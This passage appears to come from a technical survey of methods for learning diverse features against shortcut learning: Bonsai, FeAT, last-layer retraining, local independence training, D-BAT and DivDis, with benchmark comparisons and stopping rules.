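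IRMv1 can change the balance between features a network has already learned, but it rarely adds a missing one. Its penalty is zero for a network that outputs zero for every input, and Chen and colleagues prove that the network learns almost nothing when the penalty is weighted heavily and training starts from random weights. If ordinary training has already learned both the reliable feature and the shortcut well, the next IRMv1 step strengthens the reliable feature and weakens the shortcut. But if it has learned only the shortcut well, the next step weakens the reliable feature further.

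The theory accounts for how well each feature predicts the label but not for how hard the feature is to learn, so it doesn't cover the kind of simplicity bias seen in MNIST-CIFAR. The results about what happens after ordinary training also assume a linear network.

### Bonsai and FeAT on real data

Chen and colleagues compared the methods on six WILDS data sets. The table shows the results of ordinary training after each method of learning features. The measure varies because the data sets test different kinds of failure.

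| Data set and task | Measure | Ordinary features | Bonsai | FeAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camelyon17, tumours | Average accuracy | 74.3 | 74.0 | 77.8 |
| CivilComments, toxic comments | Accuracy on worst group | 55.5 | 63.3 | 68.1 |
| FMoW, land use from satellites | Accuracy in worst region | 33.6 | 31.9 | 33.1 |
| iWildCam, animals in photographs | F1 score averaged over species | 28.2 | 28.3 | 28.5 |
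| Amazon, star ratings | Accuracy at the 10th percentile of reviewers | 51.1 | 48.6 | 52.9 |
| RxRx1, genetic treatments of cells | Average accuracy | 30.2 | 24.2 | 30.7 |

Bonsai did worse than ordinary features on four of the six datasets, most clearly on RxRx1. FeAT did better on five, but three of its gains were under two points. Its 3.5-point gain on Camelyon17 was smaller than the ordinary baseline's standard deviation of 6.0 over ten seeds.

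The large gain on CivilComments mostly disappeared when Chen and colleagues used worst-group training instead of ordinary training in the later stage. Ordinary features then reached 69.5%, compared with 70.2% for Bonsai and 71.3% for FeAT.

The comparison probably understates what Bonsai can do. Chen and colleagues generally gave each method the same total number of training steps, apart from Bonsai's distillation. On Camelyon17, that was two rounds of 5,000 steps. FeAT's network benefits from both rounds, but Bonsai starts a new network in the second round and has only half the steps to train it. On RxRx1, which has 1,139 classes and needs long training, Bonsai also used smaller batches because of memory limits. Still, needing much more training to match an ordinary network is a practical disadvantage.

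FeAT's advantage was clearer on a reversed version of ColoredMNIST, where shape matched 90% of the labels and colour matched 80% in one training set and 75% in the other. With frozen features, IRMv1 reached 73.8% accuracy on ordinary features, 76.7% on Bonsai's and 82.3% on FeAT's, while the oracle reached 86.6%.

### Does ordinary training already learn enough?

Both methods assume that a network trained in the ordinary way fails to learn some useful features. In 2022, two groups of researchers argued that the network often does learn them but gives them too little weight in its last layer. If so, retraining that layer would be enough, and several rounds of feature learning would be unnecessary.

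Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski (2022), in *Domain-Adjusted Regression*, trained a network in the ordinary way on image collections that each contain several domains, holding out one domain for testing. They then froze the features and trained a new linear classifier on labelled examples from all the domains, including the test domain. They call this "cheating" because a real method wouldn't have labels from the test domain, but it shows how well a linear classifier can do with those features.

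The new classifier beat the best existing methods by roughly 10 to 15%. It usually came close to a network trained from start to finish with the same access to the test domain, but the gap was about 5% on a few domains. Features from general pretraining alone gave worse results in the same test, so the useful features must have come partly from ordinary training on the task. Rosenfeld and colleagues conclude that the main problem is finding the right classifier.

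In *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022) trained a network on a version of Waterbirds, a standard shortcut dataset, in which the background always matched the bird. The network's worst-group accuracy was 38.4%, but rose to 94% when they replaced the backgrounds in the test images with plain grey. A network trained only on birds with grey backgrounds reached 95.5%. The first network had learned to recognise the birds almost as well, but the background overrode this information when both were present.

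Deep feature reweighting (DFR) discards a trained network's last layer and trains a new one on a small set with equal numbers of examples from every group. On the standard Waterbirds data, worst-group accuracy rose from 74.9% to 92.9%, while average accuracy fell from 98.1% to 94.2%. On CelebA, worst-group accuracy rose from 46.9% to 88.3%. DFR takes much less computation than Bonsai or FeAT, but someone has to know the shortcut and label the groups.

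These networks had already been trained on ImageNet, which might explain why they recognised birds so well. Kirichenko and colleagues therefore also trained networks from scratch on images that pair an easy digit with a harder picture. Even when the digit always matched the label and worst-group accuracy was 0%, a new linear classifier could recover the harder feature if it was another digit or a piece of clothing. If it was a CIFAR photograph, the classifier couldn't recover it reliably when the digit always matched the label, but could when the digit matched in only 99% or 95% of the training images.

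### Two different tests of "enough"

Zhang and colleagues replied that ordinary features weren't rich enough on Camelyon17. When they froze those features and applied three shortcut-avoiding methods, accuracy was 69.6% with each, compared with about 78% on frozen Bonsai features. But these methods used no labels from the test hospital, whereas Rosenfeld and colleagues' classifier used labels from the test domain. Features can contain the information needed for a new setting even if a method trained without data from that setting can't identify it.

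Experiments by Chen and colleagues support this distinction. The researchers also retrained the last layer on labelled data from outside the training distribution, as DFR does. On Camelyon17, the result was 95.1% with ordinary features, 95.2% with Bonsai and 95.3% with FeAT. On CivilComments, the results were 77.3%, 77.1% and 77.3%, in the same order. Across the five data sets where the retraining worked, FeAT's largest gain over ordinary features was 1.6 points, on FMoW.

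The Camelyon17 scores may be inflated because this test divided the combined training and test data at random, so patches from the same slide could be in both parts. But all three methods had the same advantage, and the results show no clear sign that ordinary training had missed useful information. On these data sets, richer features seem to help mainly when there are no suitable labels for retraining the last layer.

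Zhang and Bottou (2022), in *Learning useful representations for shifting tasks and distributions*, give a reason to expect that some features will still be missing. Ordinary training does little to encourage a network to learn redundant features, even ones that would be useful on other data, and regularisation tends to remove any it does learn. They trained a network on the ten classes of CIFAR-10 and reused its features for CIFAR-100, a related task with 100 classes. A small penalty on the weights raised accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 91.4% to 94.9% but reduced it on CIFAR-100 from 49.7% to 29.2%.

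They also found that joining the features of independently trained networks worked better than training one network of the same size, so a richer set of features doesn't necessarily require Bonsai's multi-step procedure.

In other cases, the last layer may lack the needed features. Le, Schlötterer and Seifert (2023), in *Is Last Layer Re-Training Truly Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations?*, applied DFR to medical data and found that it could improve the worst group's accuracy but remained susceptible to shortcuts. Hameed, Nanfack and Belilovsky (2024), in *Not Only the Last-Layer Features for Spurious Correlations*, argue that networks sometimes discard important information before the last layer. They trained a new classifier on selected features from all the layers, which significantly improved worst-group accuracy on several standard benchmarks.

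### The dispute in 2025 and 2026

Later work has mostly narrowed the claim that ordinary features are enough. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) asked why retraining the last layer can help even when the new data are not balanced between groups. They first suspected that the features of training examples collapse towards their class average while those of new examples stay spread out. But in measurements on four data sets, the collapse did not seem to occur within the usual training time.

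The balance of the groups was the better explanation. Retraining on new data with the same balance as the training data didn't improve on ordinary training, but retraining on better-balanced data sharply raised worst-group accuracy. Hill and colleagues also examined AFR, which needs no group labels for retraining. It weights each new example by e^(−γp), where p is the probability the first network gave to the correct class and γ controls how strongly the weights depend on p. This gives more weight to examples the network got wrong, which are often from the smaller groups. AFR uses mistakes much as Bonsai does, but it can only reweight features that the first network already has. Hill and colleagues state that all these methods require ordinary training to have learned both the reliable feature and the shortcut.

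In *Whitening Improves Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Linear Probes*, Holstege, Wouters and colleagues (2026) trace part of the problem to the linear classifier. When a linear classifier can separate the classes perfectly, gradient training tends towards the solution that achieves a given margin with the smallest weights, which favours features with large values. Suppose colour is +5 or −5, shape is +1 or −1, and both always match the label. The smallest weights that give every example a score of at least 1 for its correct class are 5/26 for colour and 1/26 for shape. Colour then supplies 96% of the score, although it predicts the label no better than shape.

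Holstege and colleagues correct this by whitening the frozen features, which means rescaling them so that they are uncorrelated and have equal variance in every direction. Whitening needs no group labels or knowledge of the shortcut, and it improved robustness in simulations and on standard benchmarks.

They also derive a formula for simulated data with a reliable feature, a shortcut and many noise features. In one setting, the shortcut agrees with the label 90% of the time and is five times as large as the reliable feature. After whitening, the formula gives the reliable feature about 46 times as much influence as the shortcut. But as the shortcut's agreement approaches 100%, the two features' influence becomes equal, because the data contain fewer examples that distinguish them.

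Ordinary training is also most likely to leave the harder feature unlearned when the shortcut is nearly perfect, as in the proof by LaBonte and Muthukumar. On MNIST-CIFAR, Yunis found that the middle layers of networks from early rounds contained much less usable information about the photographs than those from late rounds. Retraining the last layer of an early network can't fully make up for that. Bonsai and FeAT can't easily fix it either, because they need mistakes to learn from and a perfect shortcut leaves none. Methods that restrict weights, inputs or predictions don't need such mistakes to start a second round.

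## Training models one at a time or all together

In sequential training, each model is frozen once trained, and later models must avoid the features it learned. Joint training trains all the models at once and penalises them for being alike, so every model can still change. Which method finds more distinct features depends largely on what a network learns when nothing restricts it. If the first model in a sequence learns one feature and neglects the rest, later models can be kept from using that feature alone, but if it learns a mixture, they can be blocked from using every feature in the mixture.

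### When the first model uses every feature

Ross gives an example of such a mixture in his 2018 thesis. Each point has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, which are both positive in one class and both negative in the other. Either input alone predicts the label, so a vertical or horizontal boundary separates the classes perfectly. But a network trained normally tends to learn a diagonal boundary, which uses both inputs.

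This makes find-another-explanation fail after one round. If the first model's score is x₁ + x₂, its gradient is (1, 1) everywhere. The two components are equal, so the mask covers both inputs in every example, whatever the cutoff. For a logistic model with a given level of confidence, the penalty then depends only on w₁² + w₂², which is the same for every direction of the boundary. The penalty therefore makes the second model less confident without pushing its boundary away from the diagonal.

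Changing the penalty doesn't help if the ban is strict. Suppose the diagonal model stays frozen and the next linear model must have a perpendicular gradient. The only perpendicular direction is (1, −1), which gives the score x₁ − x₂. The points (3, 1) and (1, 3) belong to the same class but score 2 and −2. If the data are symmetric about the diagonal, the second model is right half the time.

In joint training, both models are free to leave the diagonal, so one can move to the score x₁ and the other to x₂. Their gradients, (1, 0) and (0, 1), are perpendicular, and both models classify every point correctly. Ross jointly trained two networks, penalizing the squared cosine similarity of their gradients, and they learned these two boundaries.

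A soft version of the same penalty leaves sequential training a way out, however. The table shows how similar each possible second model is to the frozen diagonal one:

| Score of the second model | Squared cosine with x₁ + x₂ | Separates the classes |
|---|---|---|
| x₁ + x₂ | 1 | yes |
| x₁ | 0.5 | yes |
| x₂ | 0.5 | yes |
| x₁ − x₂ | 0 | no |

Among the boundaries that separate the classes for any points in the two quadrants, the vertical and horizontal ones have the lowest penalty, so with a suitable λ the second model could settle close to one of them, say the one that uses x₁. A third model would then have a total penalty of 0.5 for using x₂ and 1.5 for using either x₁ or the diagonal, so it would tend towards x₂. Sequential training could therefore find both rules with three models, while joint training needs two. This would only work if λ were strong enough to move the second model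 off the diagonal but not so strong that it pushed the model towards x₁ − x₂.

The two inputs in this example are equally easy to use. In MNIST-CIFAR, the digit is much easier to use than the photograph, so the first network ignores the photograph and the problem doesn't arise.

### Local independence training

Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez (2018), in *Learning Qualitatively Diverse and Interpretable Rules for Classification*, developed the joint method into a procedure they call local independence training. Two models f and g are locally independent at an input if a small step in the direction that raises g fastest leaves f unchanged. For a step of size ε along the gradient of g, written ∇g, the change in f is

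f(x + ε∇g) − f(x) ≈ ε(∇f · ∇g),

which is zero when the two gradients are perpendicular. There is also a statistical reading. If we add a tiny amount of random noise to the input, the correlation between the resulting changes in f and g equals the cosine of the angle between their gradients. Perpendicular gradients therefore mean that the two models respond independently to small disturbances.

Training minimises

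sum of every model's own prediction loss + λ × sum over all pairs of cos²(∇f, ∇g),

with the squared cosine averaged over the training examples. The gradients are those of the log-odds, the score before it becomes a probability.

Using the cosine fixes one weakness of the masked penalty, which a model could satisfy by shrinking its weights until it gave the correct class a probability of only 0.52. Shrinking all the weights of a logistic model leaves the cosine unchanged, so making a rule less confident doesn't reduce its penalty. The method also doesn't require models to use separate inputs, since two rules can share every input and still have perpendicular gradients, as 2x₁x₂ and x₁² − x₂² do.

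Ross, Pan and Doshi-Velez tested the method on three pairs of rules, including that one. For each pair, they trained only on points where both rules gave the same label, then tested on the whole square. Ordinary networks learned a blend of the two rules, while the jointly trained networks recovered both fairly well. Find-another-explanation failed even on the simplest pair, x₁ and x₂, because its first model gave weight to both inputs everywhere.

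A larger test had eight inputs and four rules, with each rule using two inputs of its own. Logistic regression, a decision tree, a random forest and a support vector machine all reached at least 99% accuracy in training. When only one rule at a time determined the label, their accuracy was between 47% and 77%, so they too had learned mixtures. Four jointly trained networks matched the four rules closely. The researchers had specified how many models to train, which nobody would know for real data.

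Images were harder because two models can follow the same rule and still have nearly perpendicular gradients. Most images of digits have pixels that never change across the training set, and a model can have a large gradient on such a pixel without any effect on its training predictions. Suppose two models both rely on x₁, and two other inputs are always zero. If the models' gradients are (1, 10, 0) and (1, 0, 10), the squared cosine is 1/101², or about 0.0001, so the penalty almost disappears. Two models can also learn the same shape with perpendicular gradients if they use alternate pixels of the object.

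The proposed remedy is to compress the images first and apply the penalty to the compressed version. In a test on pictures of simple shapes, a shape's size, horizontal position and vertical position all predicted the label. The compression partly mixed size with position. Joint training separated the two position rules almost perfectly and the size rule less well. The model that relied on size also made some errors on the training data.

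### Tests on unfamiliar data and intensive-care records

Ross, Pan and colleagues (2019), in *Ensembles of Locally Independent Prediction Models*, tested the method on five standard data sets of numerical and categorical measurements. They ran one version of the test with each data set split at random, and another in which they trained on the half of the points closest to the origin and tested on points from the outer half, so the models had to extrapolate.

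The table shows the extrapolation results as AUC, the probability that the combined models rank a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. Negative correlation learning is an older method that trains the models together and discourages them from making the same errors on the training data.

| Data set | Random restarts | AdaBoost (sequential) | Negative correlation learning | Local independence training |
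|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 0.92 | 0.92 | 0.94 | 0.96 |
| Ionosphere | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.90 | 0.96 |
| Sonar | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.78 | 0.81 |
| SPECTF | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.84 |
| Electricity | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 |

Gains were clear on two of the five data sets. On random splits, local independence training beat random restarts by 0.03 on Ionosphere and by 0.01 or less elsewhere. The method therefore helped most when the test points were unlike the training points, where two rules that agree on the training data can differ. The validation data also came from the outer half, so Ross and colleagues used labelled examples from the shifted distribution to choose λ and the number of models.

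They then predicted which intensive-care patients would die in hospital, using laboratory results, vital signs and basic demographics. With 1,000 training cases, local independence training reached an AUC of 0.711, compared with 0.684 for random restarts, 0.678 for AdaBoost and 0.697 for negative correlation learning. With the full data of more than a million cases, it scored 0.750, the same as random restarts, and the weakest penalty tried performed best in validation. A plausible explanation is that the full data rule out most of the many prediction rules that fit 1,000 cases.

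Ordinary networks associated high creatinine with slightly lower mortality. This puzzled the two intensive-care doctors the researchers consulted, because high creatinine is a sign of kidney failure. The networks were already getting much of the same information from blood urea nitrogen and urine output. When the researchers trained several models jointly, one of them linked high creatinine to higher mortality, as the doctors expected. This showed that the measurements were partly redundant, which was not apparent from the ordinary networks.

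AdaBoost was the only sequential method in these tests, and it doesn't restrict which features later models can use. The results show that joint training with a gradient penalty can beat independent training, but the tests didn't compare it with sequential training under a similar penalty.

Ross and colleagues found that the method works well in networks built from rectifiers, units whose output keeps growing with their input, but inconsistently with units that level off, such as tanh. The earlier tanh example suggests one reason. That model's gradient at the training points was about 0.0000003, and the formula adds a small constant to the denominator of the cosine to avoid dividing by zero. With the constant of 0.000001 used in the 2018 work, the squared cosine between that gradient and a gradient of 1 on the same input is about 0.0000001 instead of 1. The penalty is therefore close to zero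 for a model that is flat at the training points, even if the model depends entirely on the forbidden input.

### What joint training can lose

In joint training, the penalty also acts on the model that would otherwise have learned the simplest rule. D-BAT's objective, like the squared-cosine one, can apply to all models at once. Pagliardini and colleagues tried this with some success but found the training unstable. On a simple two-dimensional task, sequential training produced two different simple boundaries, including the one that ordinary training finds. Simultaneous training also produced two different boundaries, but both looked more complex and neither was the ordinary one.

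They consider this a serious loss because nobody knows in advance which features are shortcuts, and the simplest rule may be the right one. The same loss occurs in the quadrant example. If the true rule is x₁ + x₂ > 0, the vertical and horizontal boundaries are each right on only half of the points in the two quadrants missing from the training data, assuming those points are spread evenly. Sequential training would have kept the diagonal model, which is right on all of them. Adding the two joint models' scores recovers x₁ + x₂ here, but joint training doesn't guarantee this in general.

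Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) give what seems to be a sharper warning in *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, but it concerns a different objective. They average the models' predictions and train on the loss of that average, so no model has to be accurate by itself. If the correct answer is 10 and two models predict 110 and −90, their average is 10 and the joint loss is zero, although each model is off by 100. They measure diversity as the average loss of the individual models minus the loss of their combined prediction. By that measure, these two models are extremely diverse even though neither has learned anything new, a problem the researchers call learner collusion.

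They compared this objective with independent training on ImageNet, using eight network designs and three to ten models at a time. Independent training did better every time, by 4.2 to 13.6 percentage points. On four regression data sets, they took each model's constant offset from the group's average prediction and subtracted it from that model's predictions. This left the combined prediction unchanged but typically removed around half of the apparent diversity. Leaving out some of the models at test time also raised the error sharply, because the models' errors no longer cancelled.

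Local independence training includes every model's own prediction loss, so it would heavily penalise predictions of 110 and −90. Jeffares and colleagues put methods of that type in a separate category, and their results aren't direct evidence against local independence training. But the results illustrate a problem with both approaches, which is that models can satisfy a diversity term without learning different features. The image models with large gradients on unused pixels also did this.

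Training in sequence has its own hazard, which appears in gradient boosting. This method builds a model from many decision trees, each fitted to the errors left by all the earlier ones. In *First-Mover Bias in Gradient Boosting Explanations*, Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads (2026) studied the case where several inputs carry nearly the same information. The first tree uses one of them, often for arbitrary reasons. Its fit removes part of the signal they share, and what remains slightly favours the input already used. Over thousands of trees, the model comes to depend mainly on that input.

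Caraker and colleagues tested models with five interchangeable inputs. As they increased the number of trees, a single sequential model depended steadily more on one input, but the dependence stayed flat when they divided the same total number of trees among independent models and averaged the results. They also measured how similarly each method ranked the inputs across 50 simulated data sets, with 1 meaning identical rankings. When the correlation within each group of related inputs was 0.9, one very large sequential model scored 0.938, while averages over independent models scored about 0.977.

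This isn't evidence against find-another-explanation, because gradient boosting lets later trees reuse an input, while find-another-explanation would block the favoured input in the next round. It does show that training in sequence doesn't produce diversity by itself, so the ban has to do that. An arbitrary choice in the first round can still determine what every later round may use.

### Direct comparisons

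Teney, Abbasnejad and colleagues (2021) came closest to counting features, in *Evading the Simplicity Bias*. They built images from four blocks: a handwritten digit, a house number from the SVHN collection, an item of clothing and a CIFAR photograph. Each block alone predicts the label in training. To see which blocks a model had learned, they used four test sets, each keeping one block informative and randomising the other three.

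Their joint method penalises pairs of models whose gradients point the same way. The table gives the accuracy of the best model in each set on each block, where guessing would get 50%.

| Training | Digit | House number | Clothing | Photograph |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32 independent models | 99.7% | 50.0% | 51.2% | 50.1% |
| 8 joint models | 97.3% | 82.1% | 59.6% | 55.8% |
| 32 joint models | 95.6% | 81.8% | 69.2% | 61.1% |
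| 96 joint models | 95.8% | 84.7% | 71.7% | 61.7% |
| One model, only that block informative | 99.7% | 89.7% | 77.4% | 68.7% |

Together, the 32 independently trained models learned one feature, while 32 jointly trained models learned all four to some degree. Eight joint models did better than 32 independent ones on every block except the digit. Most of the joint models specialised in one block. Accuracy on the digit fell by two to four points, a small loss but consistent with Pagliardini and colleagues' concern that joint training weakens the simplest solution.

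On ordinary photographs the advantage was modest. In one test, models had to recognise activities such as climbing when the setting changed, for example from rock to ice. The best of 64 joint models reached 67.1%, compared with 64.9% for the best of 64 independent ones. On objects drawn or photographed in four styles, with one style held out each time, the figures were 84.2% and 82.9%. Teney and colleagues picked the best model by its test accuracy, so these scores show how accurate the best model in each set was, not the accuracy someone would get by choosing a model without test labels.

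Small sets of models are much less successful. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) compared two-member methods on a version of Waterbirds in which the background always matches the bird in training. Worst-group accuracy was 34.8% for two independent networks and 33.4% for two models trained with their implementation of Teney and colleagues' penalty. DivDis, which also trains its models jointly, reached 82.4%.

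The data can explain much of the 49-point gap between DivDis and the gradient penalty. DivDis compares predictions on unlabelled images that include birds on the wrong background, while the gradient penalty uses only the training images, where bird and background always match. Joint training can't explain the gap because both methods use it.

DivDis trains several output layers on one shared network. Lee and colleagues tracked two of these layers on a task like the quadrant example, except that the training points lay in the second and fourth quadrants. Both layers began with similar rules while they learned to fit the labels, then changed until they relied on different inputs. A first model that was frozen before the second was trained couldn't have changed in this way.

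Pagliardini and colleagues object that when the first model is fixed to a horizontal boundary on the same kind of task, DivDis's penalty is lower for a diagonal second boundary than for the vertical one. But their unlabelled points came only from the two quadrants missing from the training data, where the horizontal and vertical rules always conflict. Benoit and colleagues found that this case suits D-BAT, while DivDis does better when the rules agree half the time, as they do across the four quadrants that Lee and colleagues used. The disagreement is therefore about the unlabelled data, not the order of training.

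The same caution applies to head-to-head scores, because the penalty alone can produce a difference. When Benoit and colleagues trained both DivDis and D-BAT in sequence, DivDis could still beat D-BAT on CelebA. Its lead on the standard Waterbirds data therefore may not be due to joint training.

Comparisons between sequential and independent training are easier to interpret. They showed small gains on natural data, both for Yunis's larger networks and in the time-series experiments by Abdullayev and colleagues. Zhang and Bottou's joined networks, trained without any penalty, provided richer features than a single network of the same size. Random restarts are therefore a stronger baseline on natural images than the results on block images suggest, probably because natural images rarely contain one feature that is both perfect and far easier than the others.

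None of these studies compares how many distinct features sequential and joint training find with the same amount of computing. Only Pagliardini and colleagues compared the two methods under the same penalty, on a two-dimensional task, and they judged the result by looking at the decision boundaries. Teney and colleagues' block images would suit such a test, because the number of features is known and each has its own test set. One could train models sequentially and jointly with the same gradient penalty and the same total number of training steps, then count for each method the blocks on which at least one model does clearly better than chance.

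### Computing cost

The order of training affects total computation less than one might expect. With M models, a joint penalty compares M(M − 1)/2 pairs at every step. Sequential training compares model k with the k − 1 earlier ones, which adds up to the same number over all the rounds. With thirteen models, both methods compare 78 pairs. Only joint training can run the models in parallel, because sequential training has to finish each one before starting the next. But the earlier models in sequential training are frozen and need no updates, and find-another-explanation can compute its mask once per round and store it.

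The type of penalty matters more. Ross and colleagues report that local independence training took about 1.5 times as long as random restarts, because a penalty on gradients requires second derivatives. A penalty on predictions doesn't require second derivatives, but it does require a second batch of data. Lee and colleagues estimate that a DivDis step takes about twice the time and memory of an ordinary step, because the network processes an unlabelled batch as well as a labelled one.

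Counted the same way, two D-BAT models take at least three times as much computing as one ordinary model trained for the same number of steps. The first model takes one share, the second takes two, and running the frozen model on the unlabelled images takes a little more. Most of DivDis's advantage comes from sharing a network, which also means that more output layers need little extra computing. Teney and colleagues also put small classifiers on top of a shared network, and they ran all their experiments on one laptop.

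Pagliardini and colleagues point out that when classifiers share a frozen network, none of them can recover a feature that the network has discarded. The same problem limited To and colleagues' prototypes. Separate networks can each learn their own features from the start, but each must be trained in full. For D-BAT, searching for good settings and training on Camelyon17, Waterbirds and Office-Home took about two weeks on a single graphics processor.

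Sequential training has a practical advantage when the right number of models is unknown. The first five models in a sequence of 13 are also a complete sequence of five, so one long run covers every smaller size. Joint training needs a separate run for each size. Ross and colleagues tried joint sets of 2, 3, 5, 8 and 13 models, which meant training 31 models for each value of λ, where a sequential method would have needed 13. They tried 16 values of λ, so a complete search would take 496 models with joint training and 208 with sequential training.

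### Why Camelyon17 scores don't settle the question

Researchers have tested both sequential and joint methods on Camelyon17, though the results may not be directly comparable. The table lists accuracies at the unseen test hospital.

| Study and method | Order | Ordinary training | With the method | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues, frozen Bonsai features | sequential | 66.6% | 78.2% | 11.6 |
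| Chen and colleagues, FeAT | sequential | 74.3% | 77.8% | 3.5 |
| Pagliardini and colleagues, D-BAT with unlabelled images from the validation hospital | sequential | 80.3% | 88.8% | 8.5 |
| Pagliardini and colleagues, D-BAT with unlabelled images from the test hospital | sequential | 80.3% | 93.1% | 12.8 |
| Lee and colleagues, DivDis with unlabelled images from the validation set | joint | – | 90.4% | – |

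The baselines range from about 67% to 80%, so the methods rank differently by final score than by gain over the baseline. D-BAT is well ahead on final score, because Bonsai's final score is lower than Pagliardini and colleagues' baseline. On gain, Bonsai falls between the two versions of D-BAT.

Some of the spread in the baselines may be due to chance, because scores on this task vary a lot with the random seed. Training also differed. Pagliardini and colleagues used labelled images from the validation hospital, which can raise both the baseline and the final score.

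Whether D-BAT scores higher than DivDis depends on where its unlabelled training images come from. D-BAT's best score is 2.7 points above that of DivDis, but it used unlabelled images from the test hospital. With unlabelled images from the validation hospital, D-BAT scores 1.6 points below DivDis.

We also can't tell how much of either method's performance comes from its diversity penalty. Lee and colleagues compare DivDis with other methods that learn from unlabelled images, and the best of these, NoisyStudent, reached 86.7% without training any models to differ. Much of the gap between 67% and 90% may therefore come from access to unlabelled images. A useful test would give sequential, joint and independent training the same network, the same unlabelled images and the same labels for choosing a model, and run each over enough random seeds to average out swings of ten points.

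## Deciding when to stop

A sequence of models can end after any round, so whoever trains the models needs a way to decide whether another round is worthwhile. Researchers have proposed several stopping rules, and the rounds they report show where some of these rules fail.

### Falling accuracy and unchanging explanations

Ross and colleagues give three signs that find-another-explanation has finished: accuracy falls, the gradient maps stop changing, or the maps change only after a large increase in the penalty weight λ₁.

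These signs can mislead. On Iris-Cancer, training accuracy fell in later rounds while accuracy on the test set without flower measurements rose. Stopping at the first fall in training accuracy would have kept the model that relied most on the flowers. On Decoy MNIST, the gradient maps changed in the last round, but in some cases they went back to highlighting the grey squares. So a new map has to differ from the maps of all earlier rounds, not only from that of the previous round.

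Chak and Anderson (2026), in *Finding Multiple Interpretations in Datasets*, recommend repeating the loop until performance drops noticeably. They trained networks on METABRIC, a collection of gene activity data from breast tumours. The loss penalised each new network if its 25 most important genes, judged by input weights, included any of the top 25 from an earlier network. They compared three rounds with ten ordinary networks:

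| | Training accuracy | Validation accuracy | Test accuracy | Sparsity loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary networks (range) | 89.1–98.9% | 77.8–83.0% | 77.5–83.6% | 0.28–0.30 |
| Round 1 | 95.4% | 81.9% | 82.2% | 0.30 |
| Round 2 | 99.2% | 83.0% | 78.2% | 0.31 |
| Round 3 | 99.9% | 77.2% | 80.6% | 2.06 |

Performance dropped on some measures but not on others. Training accuracy rose every round. Validation accuracy fell by almost six points in round 3, to just below the ordinary range, but test accuracy was lowest in round 2 and then partly recovered. The clearest signal is the sparsity loss, which is meant to keep a network relying on a few genes. It was about seven times its usual size in round 3, so the third network probably got its accuracy by spreading its weights over many more genes.

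The three top-25 lists had no gene in common, whereas nine genes appeared in the lists of all ten ordinary networks. This doesn't prove that the three lists reflect separate mechanisms, because genes involved in the same biological process are often active together.

### Fixing the number of rounds in advance

Bonsai's user chooses the number of rounds beforehand. Zhang and colleagues tried two and three rounds on Camelyon17. At the test hospital, the networks from the first three rounds were 66.6%, 73.2% and 61.8% accurate. Adding the third round lowered the accuracy of the frozen combined features from 78.2% to 72.9%. Zhang and colleagues say this happened because the third round's features were less predictive and because it is harder to distil more features, including poor ones, into a network of the same size.

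A round's own accuracy is not enough to decide whether to keep it. The first network was clearly weaker than the second, yet the two together beat the second alone by five points. Accuracy also varies by chance. Over five random seeds, the standard deviation was about ten points for both the first and third networks, so the 4.8-point gap between them could easily be noise. Comparing the combined network with and without the newest round, on labelled data from an unseen hospital, would be more informative, but it requires an extra distillation each time.

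The loss test that Zhang and colleagues use to define a new feature could also serve as a stopping rule. In noisy ColoredMNIST, the second round passes this test, because shape gives a lower worst-group loss than colour can.

After that round there are four groups: images that the colour rule gets right, images it gets wrong, and the same two groups for shape. If 41% of the weight goes on the images that colour gets wrong, 19% on those that shape gets right and 40% on those that shape gets wrong, every combination of colour and shape occurs equally often with each label. A classifier that uses only colour and shape can therefore do no better than guessing on this mixture, which gives a loss of 0.693, and its worst-group loss can't be lower than that. If a third network's worst-group loss stays at 0.693 or above on held-out images, there is no sign that it has learned a new feature, and the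 sequence can end.

On real data, nobody knows this bound in advance. Computing it would require fitting a linear classifier to all the features found so far, which would bring back the merging step that Bonsai postpones until the end.

### Checking whether old features survive

FeAT stops when the training accuracy of the newest output layer falls below a threshold. Its lighter version keeps only the latest groups of examples, and Chen and colleagues warn that training accuracy may then be an unreliable sign of when to stop. They also check retention, or how well the network still classifies examples it got right in the previous round.

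They report these figures for every round on noisy ColoredMNIST and on the reversed version, where shape is the better predictor in training. The last column is inferred from the accuracies. On the noisy task, for example, the colour rule is right on 85% of training images and 10% of test images, and the shape rule is right on 75% of both.

| Task | Round | Training accuracy | Retention | OOD accuracy | Training + retention | Rule in use |
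|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy | 1 | 85.1% | – | 11.1% | – | colour |
| Noisy | 2 | 71.9% | 88.1% | 70.6% | 160% | shape |
| Noisy | 3 | 84.9% | 43.8% | 10.1% | 129% | colour |
| Reversed | 1 | 88.6% | – | 73.5% | – | mostly shape |
| Reversed | 2 | 74.3% | 85.9% | 17.3% | 160% | colour |
| Reversed | 3 | 86.1% | 48.1% | 85.4% | 134% | shape |
| Reversed | 4 | 77.3% | 29.1% | 12.5% | 106% | colour |

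In round 3 of the noisy task, the network went back to using colour. Its accuracies of 84.9% and 10.1% nearly match those of the colour rule. Retention fell to 43.8%, which is worse than guessing between two classes, so training had destroyed what the network learned in round 2.

The training-accuracy rule would have missed this. Training accuracy was 13 points higher in round 3 than in round 2, so any threshold low enough to accept round 2 would also have accepted round 3. A threshold of 80% would have rejected round 2 and left the network with colour alone.

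This probably happened because the lighter version keeps information from only the most recent rounds. After round 2, it had dropped the group of images that a model relying on colour misclassifies, so a later model could rely on colour again with little penalty.

Chen and colleagues stopped when training accuracy and retention added up to less than 130%, which they describe as a balance between 80% for training and 50% for retention. This ended the noisy task after round 2 and the reversed task after round 3. But a cutoff of 125% would have accepted the return to colour in the noisy task, and a cutoff of 135% would have rejected round 3 of the reversed task, which had the best OOD accuracy of all. Retention was similarly low in both third rounds because the network had gone back to its first feature, which happened to be the reliable one in the reversed task. Low retention therefore shows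 that the network has lost something, but not whether the feature it now uses is reliable.

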